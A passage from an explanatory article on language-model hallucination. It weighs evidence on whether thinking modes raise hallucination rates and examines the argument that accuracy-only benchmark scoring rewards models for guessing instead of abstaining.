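Thinking also can't remove a mistake already in the conversation. On legal questions, the hallucination rate rose in later turns, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers. On programming questions, the rate fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions asked for narrower fixes.

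#### Obscure things and invented things

High rates on HalluHard could mean that models make things up, or just that precise citations are hard. To separate these two explanations, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some asked about artworks and papers that don't exist, and others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones, such as work by little-known artists in local galleries.

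Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones, perhaps because they had seen just enough about a real painting to produce a guess. Tests that use only invented items may therefore miss the questions on which models are most likely to hallucinate.

GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with thinking on, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek showed the opposite trend. AbstentionBench had found that the reasoning models it tested abstained less than the models they were trained from. The GPT-5.2 result shows that switching thinking on can make a model more cautious, but it does not directly contradict AbstentionBench's finding, which concerns reasoning training.

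### Does thinking double or triple hallucination?

Some blogs make a much stronger claim. In a spring 2026 analysis, CodingFleet describes a "reasoning tax" and claims that thinking modes raise hallucination two- to threefold in all model families. It bases this on three comparisons on Vectara's summarization test: DeepSeek V3.2 with R1, Grok 3 with Grok 4 Fast, and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5 at high effort.

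None of these three comparisons tests the same model with and without reasoning. R1 is older than V3.2, and GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.4, so each reasoning model also lacks whatever improvements its developer made later. The GPT-5.4 figure of about 7% is an estimate, because that model wasn't on Vectara's leaderboard. All three comparisons also measure faithfulness to a document, so they would provide little evidence about factual recall even if the models were well matched.

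Testing the claim properly requires comparing the same model with and without reasoning. HalluHard provides three such pairs. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks a model's answers against artificial worlds rather than real-world facts, provides two more. The table uses the averages across HalluHard's four fields and for the hardest part of HalluWorld's grid test.

| Model | Test | Thinking off | Thinking on | On divided by off |
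|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | HalluHard | 71.8% | 64.8% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | HalluHard | 58.8% | 53.8% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | HalluHard | 75.8% | 76.8% | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HalluWorld | 19.5% | 17.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HalluWorld | 20.0% | 17.9% | 0.90 |

Four of the five rates fell by about a tenth and the other barely changed. HalluHard's rates were too high to double but had room to rise, and HalluWorld's could have doubled or tripled. The individual differences on HalluWorld are small and might be due to chance. Surprisingly, o3, the model whose results started the argument about reasoning and hallucination, had the lowest rate on this part of HalluWorld, at 15.5%.

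CodingFleet's own figures include a possible counterexample. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 with an AA-Omniscience index of 26.2 in adaptive thinking mode and 14.2 with no mode given. If the second figure is for the model without thinking, thinking improved its score by 12 points.

Some other tests show larger increases. Turning on thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of wrong SimpleQA answers by about two thirds, because the model abstained less. In the tests with missing tools, the reasoning version of one small Qwen3 model hallucinated more than eight times as often as its non-reasoning counterpart. So thinking or reasoning training can greatly increase hallucination on a particular task, but there's no good evidence that it generally doubles or triples the rate.

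### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

If reasoning doesn't determine a model's hallucination rate, something else must make some models guess and others abstain. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in September 2025 that the scoring of ordinary benchmarks encourages models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other things it has learned. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if the training data contains no errors, and whether or not the model reasons.

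Reasoning can prevent other kinds of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, in ten attempts it answered either two or three. R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But this kind of reasoning doesn't help when a model is asked for a fact it never learned, such as someone's birthday.

Developers could still train a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for the birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-only scoring discourages this. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

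"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a grader rate each response from 1 to 10, and an "I don't know" might still score below a reasonable answer that contains a hallucination.

Their proposal is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. The model should answer only if it's more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then pays when

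$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is the same as $p > t$. A target of 50% means a penalty of one point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of nine. (The paper lists a penalty of two points for a target of 75%, but the formula gives three.)

Kalai and colleagues want this included in the main benchmarks for mathematics, science and programming, not only in hallucination tests. Otherwise, a developer whose model learns to abstain would gain on one or two leaderboards and lose on all the others.

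### Does this explain the differences between models?

The scoring argument fits the recent results better than the idea that reasoning itself causes hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both reasoning models and have about the same knowledge, but on questions they can't answer, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always guesses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstains about half the time. This difference seems to come from what Google rewarded in training. *TruthRL* also showed that a small change in how training scores abstentions can determine whether a model abstains at all.

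However, the argument alone doesn't predict such a wide spread. Every developer faces the same benchmarks, so if only benchmark scores mattered, every model should guess. The differences make sense only if companies vary in how much they care about leaderboards relative to reliability, or in what they reward during training. That's plausible, but companies publish too little about their training to confirm it.

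The reasoning and scoring explanations also partly overlap. The usual rewards in reasoning training give no credit for an honest "I don't know", which is the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Changes in those rewards would explain why hallucination rates rose in some early reasoning models and later fell in others.

*The Reasoning Trap* is the main evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain hallucination. When copies of a model were trained with the same reward, the one required to think hallucinated tools far more often, though it also learned more.

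OpenAI may benefit from blaming benchmarks, most of which other people run, and nothing forced it to release GPT-5, which guessed often enough to have an 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. But the mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check, and an incentive to guess can be real even if a company could have resisted it.

AA-Omniscience falls short of the standard that Kalai and colleagues set because its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong but don't give the size of the penalty. Under the index's scoring, a model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it, but a model that interprets the instructions as requiring near certainty would abstain and lose points. Some of the spread could therefore come from how models interpret the instructions. Running the test at several stated penalties would show how much, because a well-calibrated model should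 abstain more as the penalty rises.

### Changing the scores

Some mainstream evaluations have begun to penalize hallucination. Artificial Analysis built a test of legal work with the legal AI company Harvey. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis checks each document a model produces against the case files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Harvey had found that when legal experts chose between two thorough documents, they often based their choice on hallucinations.

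Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited average of nine evaluations. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Even developers who only want a high overall ranking therefore have a reason to care about abstention.

But because the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, a model's overall score can fall when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong and abstains on 10%, which is roughly how Claude Fable 5.1 did. If it then learns to answer one more question in 100 that it had previously abstained on, its hallucination rate rises from 68.8% to 71.0%, although it gives no more wrong answers. The gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points to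 its overall score, and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.11. Dividing wrong answers by the total number of questions would avoid this.
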